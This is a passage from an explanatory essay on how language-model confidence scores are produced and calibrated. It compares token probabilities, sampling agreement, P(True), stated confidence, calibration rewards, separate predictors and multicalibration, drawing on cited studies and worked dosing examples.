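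They then asked the same questions again with a fifth option, not answering. GPT-4o chose it 56.6% of the time, mostly on questions where its earlier confidence had been low. When its earlier confidence was 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain. Confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as question difficulty did. A model's stated confidence also helped to predict abstention in all four models, even after allowing for token probability, although it was worse than token probability at predicting whether the answer was right. Stated confidence is therefore connected to something that also affects what the model does.

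To test whether confidence affects abstention, Kumaran and colleagues found a pattern in Gemma's internal activity that distinguished confident from unconfident answers, then added or subtracted it while Gemma processed a question. Gemma abstained 66.5% of the time when they lowered confidence as far as they could and 7.0% when they raised it. The effect is large, but the evidence is weakened by how they defined a confident answer. They used the difference between the probability of the best option and the probability of abstaining, so the pattern may partly represent an inclination to answer. The result with GPT-4o avoids this objection because its confidence was recorded before it had the option to abstain.

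The models were worse at following a rule about confidence. Kumaran and colleagues told them to answer only if their confidence was above a certain threshold. When GPT-4o's measured confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. One possible reason is that the 80% came from token probabilities, which agreed only loosely with the models' own confidence ratings. Gemma hardly responded to the instruction until the researchers tried 20 rewordings and chose the one that worked best.

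These models therefore have something that functions partly as a degree of belief. It responds to evidence, though not always sensibly, and affects whether they answer, but it isn't necessarily accurate. Kumaran and colleagues could predict both measures of Gemma's confidence fairly well from its internal activity just before it answered, but they could barely tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They scored 0.59 at telling them apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

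## What does the number measure, given how it was produced?

In the experiments with GPT-4o and Gemma, token probabilities agreed only loosely with the confidence levels the models picked for themselves, partly because the two methods measure different things. Developers can get a confidence score for an answer in at least five ways.

| Method | How the system arrives at 90% | What the 90% describes |
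|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The tokens of the answer have a combined probability of 0.9. | How text like the training data would continue |
| Sampling agreement | Nine of ten repeated answers say the same thing. | Repeated attempts at this question |
| Asking "is this true?" | The model sees its own answer and gives the token "True" a probability of 0.9. | This answer, as the model rates it |
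| Stated confidence | The model writes "90%". | Nothing definite, unless training has tied the number to a record of right and wrong answers |
| Separate predictor | A second model, trained on graded answers, outputs 0.9. | How often similar answers were right |

### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and multiplying these along a phrase gives the probability of the whole phrase. The numbers first take shape in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text. For each token in the collection, the training program calculates a penalty:

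penalty = −log(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

The program then adjusts the model to make the average penalty smaller. Nothing in the formula refers to truth.

Suppose 100 passages in the collection give the maximum dose of a medicine. Sixty give an outdated eight tablets a day, and 40 give the correct four. The average penalty is lowest, at 0.67, when the model gives "eight" a probability of 60% and "four" 40%. A model that gave "four" 90% would have an average penalty of 1.42, so pretraining would push it toward 60% for the wrong dose. The 60% is an accurate forecast of what such a passage will contain, even though eight tablets is too many. A real model also learns from related text, such as articles on why the dose was lowered, so its probabilities need not match a simple count.

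As the first section noted, different wordings of a claim split its probability between them, and the split can change with the prompt. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives the example of a model that assesses a patient. With one prompt, the model gives "urgent review" a probability of 45% and "immediate escalation" 15%. After the prompt is reworded without adding information, the figures are 20% and 40%, though the total is still 60%. That 60% is only the probability that the model will write something meaning "urgent". Dixon argues that such figures must be compared with known cases before they are read as the probability that the patient's condition is urgent. In the example, the comparison lowers the figure from 60% to 51%.

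Token probabilities can be a poor match even for what people would write. In *Predict the Next Word*, Ilia and Aziz (2024) used 2,687 openings from English texts, for each of which about 40 people had supplied the next word. They measured the distance between two sets of next-word probabilities on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Two halves of the human group differed by 0.42 on average. The distance from people was 0.64 for GPT-2 and 0.76 for the ChatGPT of the time. Both models are old, but ChatGPT, the worse match, was the one that had been trained further after pretraining.

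### Calibration after pretraining

Pretraining nevertheless tends to produce calibrated probabilities, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If all the statements to which a model gives more than a certain probability make up 30% of the text it generates but only 20% of the training text, scaling down their probabilities would reduce the average penalty. Pretraining should make such a simple improvement, so the two shares should end up close together.

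This argument compares the model's text with the training text. It applies to truth only because Kalai and colleagues assume, for their proof, that the training text contains no errors. They add that real training text contains many errors, which models can repeat.

They also reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. After pretraining, the model's probabilities for the letters A, B, C and D were close to how often those letters were right. In a text that contains an exam question and its answer, the next letter is usually the correct one, so predicting the text is nearly the same task as predicting the truth. The two tasks differ when, for example, most passages about a drug give an outdated dose, because the most likely next words are then wrong.

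A calibrated model can still write many falsehoods. If the training text never mentions a certain person's birthday, the best a model can do is spread its probability over all the dates of the year. When it has to write a date, it picks one more or less at random and is almost certainly wrong. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The low token probability would show that the date is a guess, but the sentence the user reads looks as definite as any other.

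### Calibration after later training

Chatbots go through further training after pretraining. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. In the OpenAI results, GPT-4 was much less well calibrated after this stage than before it.

Suppose that, given the model's information, answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has a 40% chance. A model that writes A 60% of the time and B 40% will be right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while a model that always writes A will be right 60% of the time. Rewarding right answers therefore pushes the probability of writing A toward 100%, while the chance that A is right stays at 60%.

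Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame on the tests developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

They propose that a test should instead state a confidence target, t, and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − 9(1 − p) points on average, which is above zero only if p is above 90%. If a model followed this rule perfectly, each answer it gave would mean "more than 90% confident", even if it stated no number. GPT-4o fell far short of this when researchers gave it thresholds to follow, as the previous section described.

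### Sampling agreement

A system can avoid the problem of wording by counting whole answers. It runs the same question through the model several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and reports the share of answers in the largest group. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all count as one answer.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues tested whether this share is calibrated. They ran more than 650 experiments on models of many sizes, using trivia and math questions. Each model answered every question 50 times, and the researchers checked how often its most common answer was right. Models that had only gone through pretraining were well calibrated in nearly every case when they answered directly. If 70% of such a model's attempts agreed, the common answer was right about 70% of the time. Even models with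 under a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were well calibrated.

The explanation extends the argument about simple improvements. Suppose that on some set of questions, 70% of a model's attempts at each question give the same answer, but that answer is right for only 60% of the questions. Pretraining could then reduce the penalty by making every wording of the common answer less likely. But the adjustment has to start with the first token, before the model has produced an answer, so it is possible only if the model already contains information about which answers it is likely to give. That is plausible for a question like the capital of France, but less so for a long math problem, where the model reaches the answer only by working through the steps.

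The theory therefore predicts poor calibration when models write out their reasoning, and Nakkiran and colleagues found it on math problems. Pretrained models that reasoned step by step were underconfident. Their most common answer was nearly always right, even though many of their attempts gave other answers.

The researchers also trained a small add-on to predict, from the question alone, which answers a model would give. Models whose answers were easy to predict this way were also better calibrated. The researchers have proved that a model is calibrated if and only if no simple improvements of a certain kind are left to make, but it is still an assumption that pretraining finds them all.

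Later training often made models poorly calibrated, usually overconfident. The clearest evidence comes from three versions of Mistral 7B. The pretrained version and a version further trained to imitate example answers were fairly well calibrated. The third, which had also learned from pairs of answers marked as better and worse, was much too confident. This fits the theory, since imitating example answers uses the same penalty as pretraining.

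### One question, ten attempts

Sampling agreement is easy to confuse with the probability that the displayed answer is right. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the maximum dose ten times. It gives the right answer (four tablets) six times and a wrong answer (eight tablets) four times.

| | When the screen shows A | When the screen shows B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts that gave this answer | 60% | 40% |
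| Question-level confidence | 60% | 60% |
| Ideal response-level confidence | near 100% | near 0% |

Question-level confidence is the same in both columns because it describes how often the model gets the question right, whichever answer comes up. It differs from sampling agreement. If B were the right answer, 60% of the attempts would still agree on A, but question-level confidence would be 40%. A system needs an answer key to measure the share of right answers, but not to measure agreement.

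Yang and colleagues write the two targets as formulas. Let x be a question, ŷ an answer to it, and C(x, ŷ) equal 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Ideal response-level confidence = C(x, ŷ)

Question-level confidence = the average of C(x, ŷ) over all the answers ŷ that the model might give to x

The response-level score with the lowest possible Brier score is provably always 0 or 1. Only a system that knew the right dose could achieve this. A realistic system might give A 85% and B 20%.

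A second proof shows how much a perfect question-level score leaves out:

average response-level Brier score = question-level Brier score + variance of C

Here the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Giving 60% confidence for every attempt earns a perfect Brier score of 0 at the question level. For individual answers, the Brier score is 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 for writing "50%" every time. The 60% is therefore almost no help to someone deciding whether to take the eight tablets on the screen.

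Question-level confidence is more useful to a developer who has to decide how many attempts to pay for. Ten attempts will almost always produce at least one right answer if the question has a 60% success rate, but will do so less than 10% of the time if the rate is 1%.

To see how far the two targets differ in practice, Yang and colleagues had three open models answer each question from seven datasets 100 times. On trivia questions where one randomly chosen answer was wrong, the model's success rate ranged from 0 to 100%. A single answer is weak evidence of the rate, and even ten give only a rough estimate, since a model with a true success rate of 60% gets exactly six out of ten right only about a quarter of the time.

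### Asking the model about its answer

A method that needs less computation is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and take the probability it gives the token "True". Researchers call this probability P(True). It applies to that specific answer, as a measure of response-level confidence should. But because it is still a token probability, training that pushes token probabilities toward 0 and 100% can distort it too.

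The wording of the prompt determines what P(True) measures. Yang and colleagues asked models whether they could answer a question, without showing them an answer, so P(True) estimated question-level confidence rather than confidence in a particular answer. They changed the prompt for stated confidence in the same way. A user who sees only "90%" can't tell whether the developer's prompt showed the model an answer.

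Stated confidence is one step further from the model's probabilities. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, points out that neither pretraining nor training on people's preferences requires a stated probability to match the frequency of right answers. Dixon treats the stated number as a separate measurement, which may reflect rounding or habits of following instructions. In Dixon's tests of two models on financial text, a calibrated estimate based on phrase probabilities was more accurate than the stated number.

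Earlier evidence favored the stated number. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and similar models on three sets of questions. Their stated confidence was usually better calibrated than their token probabilities, often with about half the calibration error. But the models had already been trained on human feedback, which may have made their token probabilities less calibrated and therefore a weak baseline.

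More recent results depend heavily on the model. Yang and colleagues compared question-level scores with random numbers between 0 and 1. On trivia questions, the stated confidence of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b had a Brier score of 0.12, against 0.26 for random numbers. On a set of hard factual questions, the stated confidence of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B scored 0.47, worse than the 0.31 for random numbers. Qwen3-8B could answer only 3% of those questions, so it must have claimed high confidence on many it couldn't answer.

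Software can also display a number called "confidence" that is a transformed probability. Brom examined two models, Laya and Jev, that choose among options supplied by a program. If the best of k options has probability p, Jev reports this confidence:

confidence = (k × p − 1) / (k − 1)

The formula gives 0 for a pure guess and 1 for certainty. A confidence of 90% corresponds to a probability of 95% with two options and 91% with ten. Laya's "confidence" field instead measures how concentrated the probabilities are, and Laya reports the plain probability under another name. With two options, 90% in the "confidence" field corresponds to a probability of almost 99%.

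### Rewarding a calibrated number

Training can give stated confidence a definite meaning. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, developed a method called RLCR, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons about a question, gives an answer, considers how it might be wrong, and writes a confidence q between 0 and 1. The training program then calculates a reward:

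reward = C − (q − C)²

As before, C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term rewards being right, and the second subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81.

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. The model's average reward is 0.36 if it writes 60%, 0.27 if it writes 90%, and 0.20 if it writes 100%. For any true probability p, the model gets the highest average reward by writing p, and that reward is p². Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

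The reward for right answers is needed because, with the Brier part alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and writing 0%. Damani and colleagues show that under some other scoring rules, a deliberately wrong answer could still score better than an honest attempt, even with the reward for right answers. With a logarithmic penalty, for instance, the honest 60% answer would earn about −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer marked 0% would earn 0.

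The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset where each answer depends on combining two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had reason to be unsure. They then tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six datasets not used in training.

| Training | HotpotQA: answers right | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six unseen datasets: answers right | Six unseen datasets: calibration error |
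|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| The same, with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 7 points | 53.9% | 24 points |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

On the unseen datasets, rewarding only right answers made calibration worse than it was after pretraining, while RLCR roughly halved the error to 21 points, which is still large for anyone deciding how far to trust a "90%". MIT EECS's own article, *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, reports a reduction in calibration error of up to 90% and mentions both familiar and new tasks. A reduction of that size occurred on HotpotQA, but the average reduction over the unseen datasets is much smaller.

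The reward seems to have mattered more than the written reflection. When Damani and colleagues told the conventionally trained model to analyze its uncertainty before giving a number, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 37 to 34 points. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its error from 3 to 9 points.

A model's confidence can also be checked without knowing the right answers. If a model gives several different answers to a question and only one can be right, its confidence in them should add up to no more than 100%. A model that is 80% confident in four tablets on one attempt and 70% confident in eight on another must be overconfident at least once. The RLCR model's sums were close to 100% on HotpotQA, but often higher on datasets it hadn't been trained on.

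After RLCR training, a stated 90% is a response-level score, meaning that it applies to the answer the model has just given. Its reference class is the set of training questions. Under RLCR, the model learns only whether each of its answers was right, and it can use anything in the question or its own reasoning to tell strong answers from weak ones. Lin and colleagues instead trained GPT-3 with its accuracy on a whole type of question as the target.

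### A separate predictor

A developer can also leave the chatbot as it is and train a second model to rate its answers. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, collected questions, the answers that various models gave, and a grade for each answer. They then trained a language model to read a question and an answer and predict "yes" if the answer is right or "no" if it is wrong. The probability the model assigns to "yes" is the confidence score.

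In one study, researchers found no sign that a model is the best judge of its own answers. They trained two large models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to predict from the question alone whether Llama would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions were correct 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. When the predictors could also see the answers, Qwen judged both models' answers more accurately than Llama did, probably because it knew more of the right answers. These results concern only the ability to predict correctness, and don't rule out that models have other kinds of knowledge about themselves.

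Xiao and colleagues then trained a small model on eight models' graded answers to a general exam in 57 subjects. On new exam questions, the small model's calibration error was 2 to 3 points for the two models in their main comparison, while P(True) had an error of about 20 points. On a trivia dataset it hadn't seen, the small model's error was 10.5 points. Adjusting its scores with 5% of that data reduced the error to about 3 points.

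Such a score therefore supports the "similar answers" reading in the first section's table, and the graded answers used to train or adjust it are the reference class. What counts as similar depends on what the predictor is given. A predictor given only the question learns which questions the models tend to get right. If it is also given the chosen option, it can use its own knowledge of the subject. If it is given the full text, it also learns from the phrasing, since "I believe the answer is 4" may be correct at a different rate than a plain "4". Each addition improved the predictions. If a company later changed its chatbot's writing style, a predictor that relied on phrasing might become less accurate even if the answers stayed the same.

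Yang and colleagues tested a simpler predictor, which reads a model's internal activity before the model writes anything and therefore estimates question-level confidence. It generally did best for two of their three models and took almost no compute to run. Some of its scores overstate how well it works. On the hard factual questions, it had a Brier score of 0.03 for Qwen3-8B, far better than the 0.47 for stated confidence. But Qwen3-8B got only 3% of those questions right, so giving every question 3% confidence would have scored at least as well.

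### The methods on long scientific answers

Most of these experiments used questions with short answers. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on long answers, using 685,000 responses from up to 20 open models. Its seven math and science datasets ranged from grade-school arithmetic to graduate-level physics, chemistry and biology. Answers averaged 286 tokens on the easiest dataset and 2,403 on the hardest. The researchers saved each response and applied every method to the same ones, so differences between methods can't come from testing them on different responses.

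Müller and colleagues first looked at the token probabilities of the letters A to D in multiple-choice questions. Many chatbots put nearly all the probability on one letter, whether or not it was right. Models from the French company Mistral were mostly an exception. Among models that reason at length before answering, the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept their probability spread over several letters and stayed fairly well calibrated, while OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one letter early. The researchers suspect that differences in training explain this, but the companies don't publish enough about their methods to test it.

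For the long answers they compared four methods, and only sampling agreement was well calibrated.

The models stated the same few high confidence values over and over, and for most models these values had no relation to whether the answer was right. The gpt-oss models did somewhat better on hard questions, which fits what Yang and colleagues found for gpt-oss-20b. P(True) was close to 100% for many models, probably for the same reason their letter probabilities were so extreme.

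The remaining method gives each token a score that reflects whether likely alternatives would contradict it, then multiplies the scores. This doesn't work for long answers, because the product shrinks as tokens are added. If every token scored 99%, an answer of 286 tokens would score about 6%, and one of 2,403 tokens would score almost zero.

When nearly every answer has the same score, adjusting the scores afterward can't separate right answers from wrong ones. It can only move all the scores to the model's average accuracy. The calibration error may then be very low, as with the chatbot in the first section that put "75% confident" under every answer.

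Müller and colleagues say their result confirms and extends the work of Nakkiran and colleagues, but the two studies' findings are hard to reconcile. Nakkiran and colleagues found that sampling agreement was often badly calibrated in chatbots and in models that reason step by step, including on grade-school math problems that both studies used. The studies differ in models, prompts and number of attempts, and it is unclear which difference matters.

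They also summarize calibration differently. One of the main measures in the 2026 study is the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which can be perfect even when every score is 20 points too high. The study also includes calibration plots, which would reveal such an error, and describes the agreement scores as well aligned.

The models in the benchmark have 7 to 70 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest commercial chatbots. Sampling agreement also takes a lot of compute, since each score in the benchmark required ten long answers. The method fails when a model repeats the same mistake.

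Measuring agreement between attempts works best when each question has one final answer, such as a number or a choice among options, because the system can then tell whether two attempts agree. Ten attempts at the medicine question would produce ten lists of claims that match on some points and differ on others, so no single percentage would describe how much they agree.

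## Does calibration hold for questions like mine?

Whichever method produces a confidence score, the score can be calibrated on average over a set of questions, such as 1,000 that a chatbot has answered with "90% confident", and still mislead everyone who reads it.

| Questions | Answers marked 90% | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday facts | 800 | 768 | 96% |
| Drug doses | 200 | 132 | 66% |
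| Together | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

Over the 1,000 answers, the mark is perfectly calibrated. But someone who asks about a dose has a 34% risk of getting a wrong answer, more than three times the 10% implied by the mark. Someone who asks about an everyday fact has only a 4% risk and may waste time checking. Vranas and Gigerenzer's surgeon was likewise calibrated over all patients but not over the younger or the older ones.

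### Calibration within groups

Group calibration means that confidence matches accuracy within each of several named groups, as well as on average. Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024), in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, define a version in which every question, together with its answer, belongs to exactly one group. A score is QA-calibrated (QA stands for "question and answer") if, for every confidence p and every group s:

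P(correct | confidence = p, group = s) = p

If there is only one group, this is ordinary calibration. In the example above, the formula fails for both groups.

To form the groups, a small language model turns each question and answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A program then splits the collection in two by one of these numbers, splits each part by another, and so on. More splits produce more groups, and the texts within each group are more alike. Nobody has to name the topics in advance, but users can't easily tell which group their question is in.

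The correction needs a calibration set, a collection of answers that somebody has already graded. Within each group, the program sorts the answers by their original confidence and divides them into bins of about equal size. Suppose one bin holds 50 dose answers with original confidence around 90%, and 33 of them were right. The system then shows 66% for any new dose answer whose original confidence falls in that bin. A variant first fits a curve to each group's record and adjusts the curves of small groups toward the overall curve.

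Manggala and colleagues tested this on two open models, Mistral and Gemma. On MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, the models' stated percentages had a within-group calibration error of about 64 points. The best ordinary correction, which ignores groups, reduced this to 26 points for Mistral and 23 for Gemma. The variant with curves reduced it to 15 for both, which is still large. The comparison favors the new method, because the researchers measured the error on the same groups they had fitted the correction to.

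### Multicalibration

A question about a child's dose of a new antibiotic belongs to several groups at once, including medicine, children and new drugs. Multicalibration, which computer scientists introduced in 2018 in research on algorithmic fairness, requires calibration in all of them. For every confidence p and every group g on a list of groups that may overlap:

P(correct | confidence = p, question belongs to g) = p

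In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to language models. They grouped questions by clustering those with similar meanings, and separately by having a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether it requires high-school knowledge or is ambiguous. The second method takes more computation but gives groups that people can understand.

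In practice, the definition has to allow some error:

average squared gap in g < α / (share of all answers that belong to g)

The gap is the difference between confidence and the share of right answers, and α is a tolerance the developer chooses. The limit on the gap has the group's share of all answers in its denominator, so it is looser for rare groups, and people with unusual questions get the weakest guarantee. With α = 0.001, the typical gap (the square root of the average squared gap) can be as large as about 4.5 points in a group that makes up half of all answers and almost 32 points in a group that makes up 1%.

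The basic correction algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Round all confidence scores to a grid, such as whole percentages.
2. For each combination of a group and a confidence level, find the gap, square it, and multiply it by the combination's share of all answers.
3. Stop if every group is within the tolerance.
4. Otherwise, take the combination with the largest result, shift all its scores by the gap, and start again.

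For the 1,000 answers, the result from step 2 is 0.2 × 0.24² = 0.0115 for doses and 0.8 × 0.06² = 0.0029 for everyday facts. The algorithm therefore corrects the doses first, from 90% to 66%, and then raises the everyday facts to 96%. Apart from rounding, each correction lowers the Brier score by its step 2 result, so the score falls from 0.0900 to 0.0785 and then to 0.0756. The process has to end because the score can't fall below zero.

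Overlapping groups can force the algorithm to correct the same answers more than once. Suppose "children" is also on the list, and 50 of the 200 dose answers concern children, with only 20 of them right. After moving all the dose answers to 66%, the algorithm lowers these 50 to 40%. The other 150 are still marked 66%, but 112 of them, or about 75%, are right, so the algorithm has to raise them.

Some combinations contain so few answers that the algorithm adjusts scores to fit chance variation. In tests by Detommaso and colleagues, the basic algorithm had a worse Brier score than ordinary calibration on all six datasets. They improved it by correcting larger sets of answers at a time, adjusting scores along a curve, and stopping when a separate set of answers showed no further gain.

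They then measured the gap between P(True), a model's rating of how likely its own answer is to be correct, and its actual accuracy in each of 16 MMLU topics, averaged over four older models. The table shows the typical gap, in percentage points, for four of the topics.

| Topic | No correction | Ordinary calibration with bins | Ordinary calibration with a curve | Improved multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
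| Medicine | 25 | 23 | 8 | 8 |
| Law | 36 | 22 | 10 | 9 |
| Security | 39 | 18 | 19 | 15 |
| Religion | 30 | 18 | 26 | 25 |

Multicalibration beat the ordinary curve in all 16 topics, but usually only slightly. In medicine, the curve alone produced nearly all the improvement. In religion, the multicalibrated scores were still 25 points off, and simple bins did better. One reason may be that the algorithm's groups came from the yes-or-no questions, not from these topics. A developer who advertises multicalibrated scores promises nothing specific about medicine unless medicine was one of the groups.

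### Which groups to use

Medicine belongs on the list because wrong medical answers can hurt people, but checking other groups may reveal more errors. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) examines answers about computer security from Qwen3-8B, which reasons in writing before answering. Among answers with a corrected confidence of 70–80%, confidence averaged 76.1% and 74.7% were right, so the group looks well calibrated overall. Within that group, however, only 50.0% of answers were right when the written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% of the rest.

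They therefore added groups based on features of the reasoning, such as whether the model expressed uncertainty, revised an earlier claim or checked a step. On four question sets, this lowered the Brier score by 4.5–15.0% compared with using topics alone, while calibration within topics stayed about the same. Groups based only on the reasoning also improved calibration within topics, though the algorithm had no information about the topics. A model's reasoning can therefore be a better guide to the risk of error than the subject of the question.

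The written reasoning only has to keep the same statistical relation to errors, even if it isn't a faithful account of what the model computed. Adding groups at random doesn't help. Fedorova and colleagues prove that with this kind of algorithm, extra groups can lower the Brier score only if they carry information about errors that the existing groups miss.

### When two models disagree

Two models can both fit the data on every group anyone has checked and still make very different predictions for many individual cases. Roth and Tolbert describe a hospital that decides which patients get home visits from a nurse by predicting who will return within 12 weeks. If two equally good models would lead to visits for different patients, the choice of model seems arbitrary.

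Their solution is to treat the disagreement itself as a new group. Suppose the models' predictions differ by more than ε for some patients, and let D be those for whom the first model's prediction is higher. Then:

average prediction of model 1 over D − average prediction of model 2 over D > ε

The share of patients in D who actually return will be a single number, so it can't be within ε/2 of both averages. At least one model's average must therefore be off by more than ε/2 for this group.

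For example, suppose D contains 1,000 patients, and the first model gives them an average risk of 50% and the second 20%. If 200 return, the second model was right on average and the first was 30 points too high. If 350 return, both were 15 points off. The hospital can shift a wrong model's predictions for this group, which lowers that model's Brier score, and then look for a new disagreement. Supporters of either model have a reason to accept the change, because it makes the predictions more accurate.

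The process can't go on for long. As long as the models disagree by more than ε on at least a fraction ε of all patients, one model is higher for at least half of those patients, or the other is. The larger part contains at least ε/2 of all patients, and one of the models is off by more than ε/2 there. Correcting it lowers its Brier score by at least:

(ε/2) × (ε/2)² = ε³/8

The Brier score can't go below zero, so only a limited number of corrections is possible.

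Roth and Tolbert consider two models with Brier scores of at most 0.1. They estimate that getting the final models to agree to within 5 points on 95% of cases, with 95% certainty, takes about 800 rounds and at most 34,000 cases with known outcomes. A computer can finish the rounds in seconds. The estimate leaves out constant factors, so the true requirement could be several times larger, but it doesn't grow with the amount of detail recorded about each patient.

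The same procedure would work for two methods that score a chatbot's answers. If one method scores a set of answers about doses at 90% and the other scores them at 60%, those answers are worth paying to grade.

Roth and Tolbert stress that the result does not settle the probability for a single case. The two final models may still disagree widely about up to 5% of patients, and any given patient may be among them. The argument also needs a group large enough to count, and Alfred, the only Canadian former scout at the rodeo, has no such group.

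Two models can also agree and both be wrong about a group. If both give 90% to all 1,000 answers in the first example, they never disagree, so the procedure never starts, even though only 66% of the dose answers are right. To find the problem, someone still has to think of checking the dose answers separately.

### Hard and easy questions

Difficulty is one of the most consistent reasons calibration differs between groups of questions. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models were 88% confident and right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance test, of which they solved 58.6%, but nearly all were underconfident on easier questions about science and reading comprehension.

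These sets differ in subject as well as difficulty, so the researchers built a test that changes only the difficulty. They gave a model a person's sex and an age the person had reached, then asked it to guess the age at death and give its confidence that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the true probability for each guess.

| Margin | Average confidence | True probability |
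|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| Within 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

The true probability rose by 82 percentage points from the hardest version to the easiest, but confidence rose by only 46. Psychologists have long known this pattern in people as the hard-easy effect. It appears whenever confidence changes too little with difficulty. A model that writes "80%" slightly too often will be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, even if it isn't overconfident in general.

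The effect was much weaker in the five models marketed as reasoning models. Claude Haiku 3, an older chat model, averaged 80% confidence on the lifespan questions, where the true average was 53%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, both figures were between 53% and 54%. The models may have seen the life tables during training, so they could do worse on unfamiliar questions of the same kind.

Newer models can still be overconfident on hard questions. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. The model's stated chances of success were much too high, but they were usually higher for the conjectures it went on to solve than for those it didn't. A mathematician could have used them to decide which conjectures to try first, but not to predict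 how many the model would solve.

### The same number from different models

The same percentage can also mean different things from different models. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question they tested. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about physical puzzles and about exact words in well-known books, but slightly underconfident on questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. It was one of Google's newest models at the time, yet it was worse calibrated than the previous generation of models.

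Confidence and accuracy differ even more when models guess who wrote a text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text, without web access or a list of candidates, and asked for the author's name and a confidence. On recent public texts, Claude Fable 5.2 had an average confidence of 17% but was right 27% of the time. When its confidence was 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time, so even a name given with 30% confidence was probably correct.

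DeepSeek V4.1 Flash erred in the opposite direction. It had the highest average confidence of the five models but did very poorly on every kind of text. For example, it named the right author for 5.4% of a large set of anonymous conference reviews, compared with 55.4% for Fable 5.2. It gave a wrong name with at least 80% confidence in 5.1% of all its answers, while Fable 5.2 did so in 0.3%.

A good record on one task doesn't necessarily extend to a similar one. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a test in which six frontier models judged an author's age, not identity, from the writing. For five of the six, confidence was either unrelated to whether the model was right or higher when it was wrong. Models tended to treat a passage's style as evidence of who wrote it, and the models that made this mistake most severely had confidence levels of 73–88%.

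Images from biology laboratories are harder still. In *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026), scientists wrote 161 questions about images such as stained gels, cell counts and maps of DNA, and kept only those on which independent experts agreed. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 5, where 4 meant "likely correct". Even for the best model, only 30% of the answers rated 4 or 5 were right. The ratings aren't percentages, so an exact calibration error can't be calculated, but answers rated at least "likely correct" should be right more than 30% of the time.

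Two of the nine models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Mistral Medium 3.5, rated more than 96% of their answers 4 or 5, so their ratings are almost useless for choosing which answers to check. For the other seven, highly rated answers were 6 to 20 points more accurate than the rest.

Rankings of models by calibration also need caution, because the models differ in how many questions they get right. According to *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a fair comparison has to control for accuracy, and doing so can change the ranking.

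### From test questions to users' questions

A developer measures calibration on a test set and then releases the system to users who ask other things. The simplest problem is a different mix of questions. Suppose a pharmacy puts the chatbot from the first example on its website, where 80% of the questions are about doses. If nothing else changes, the share of right answers among those marked 90% is:

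0.8 × 66% + 0.2 × 96% = 72%

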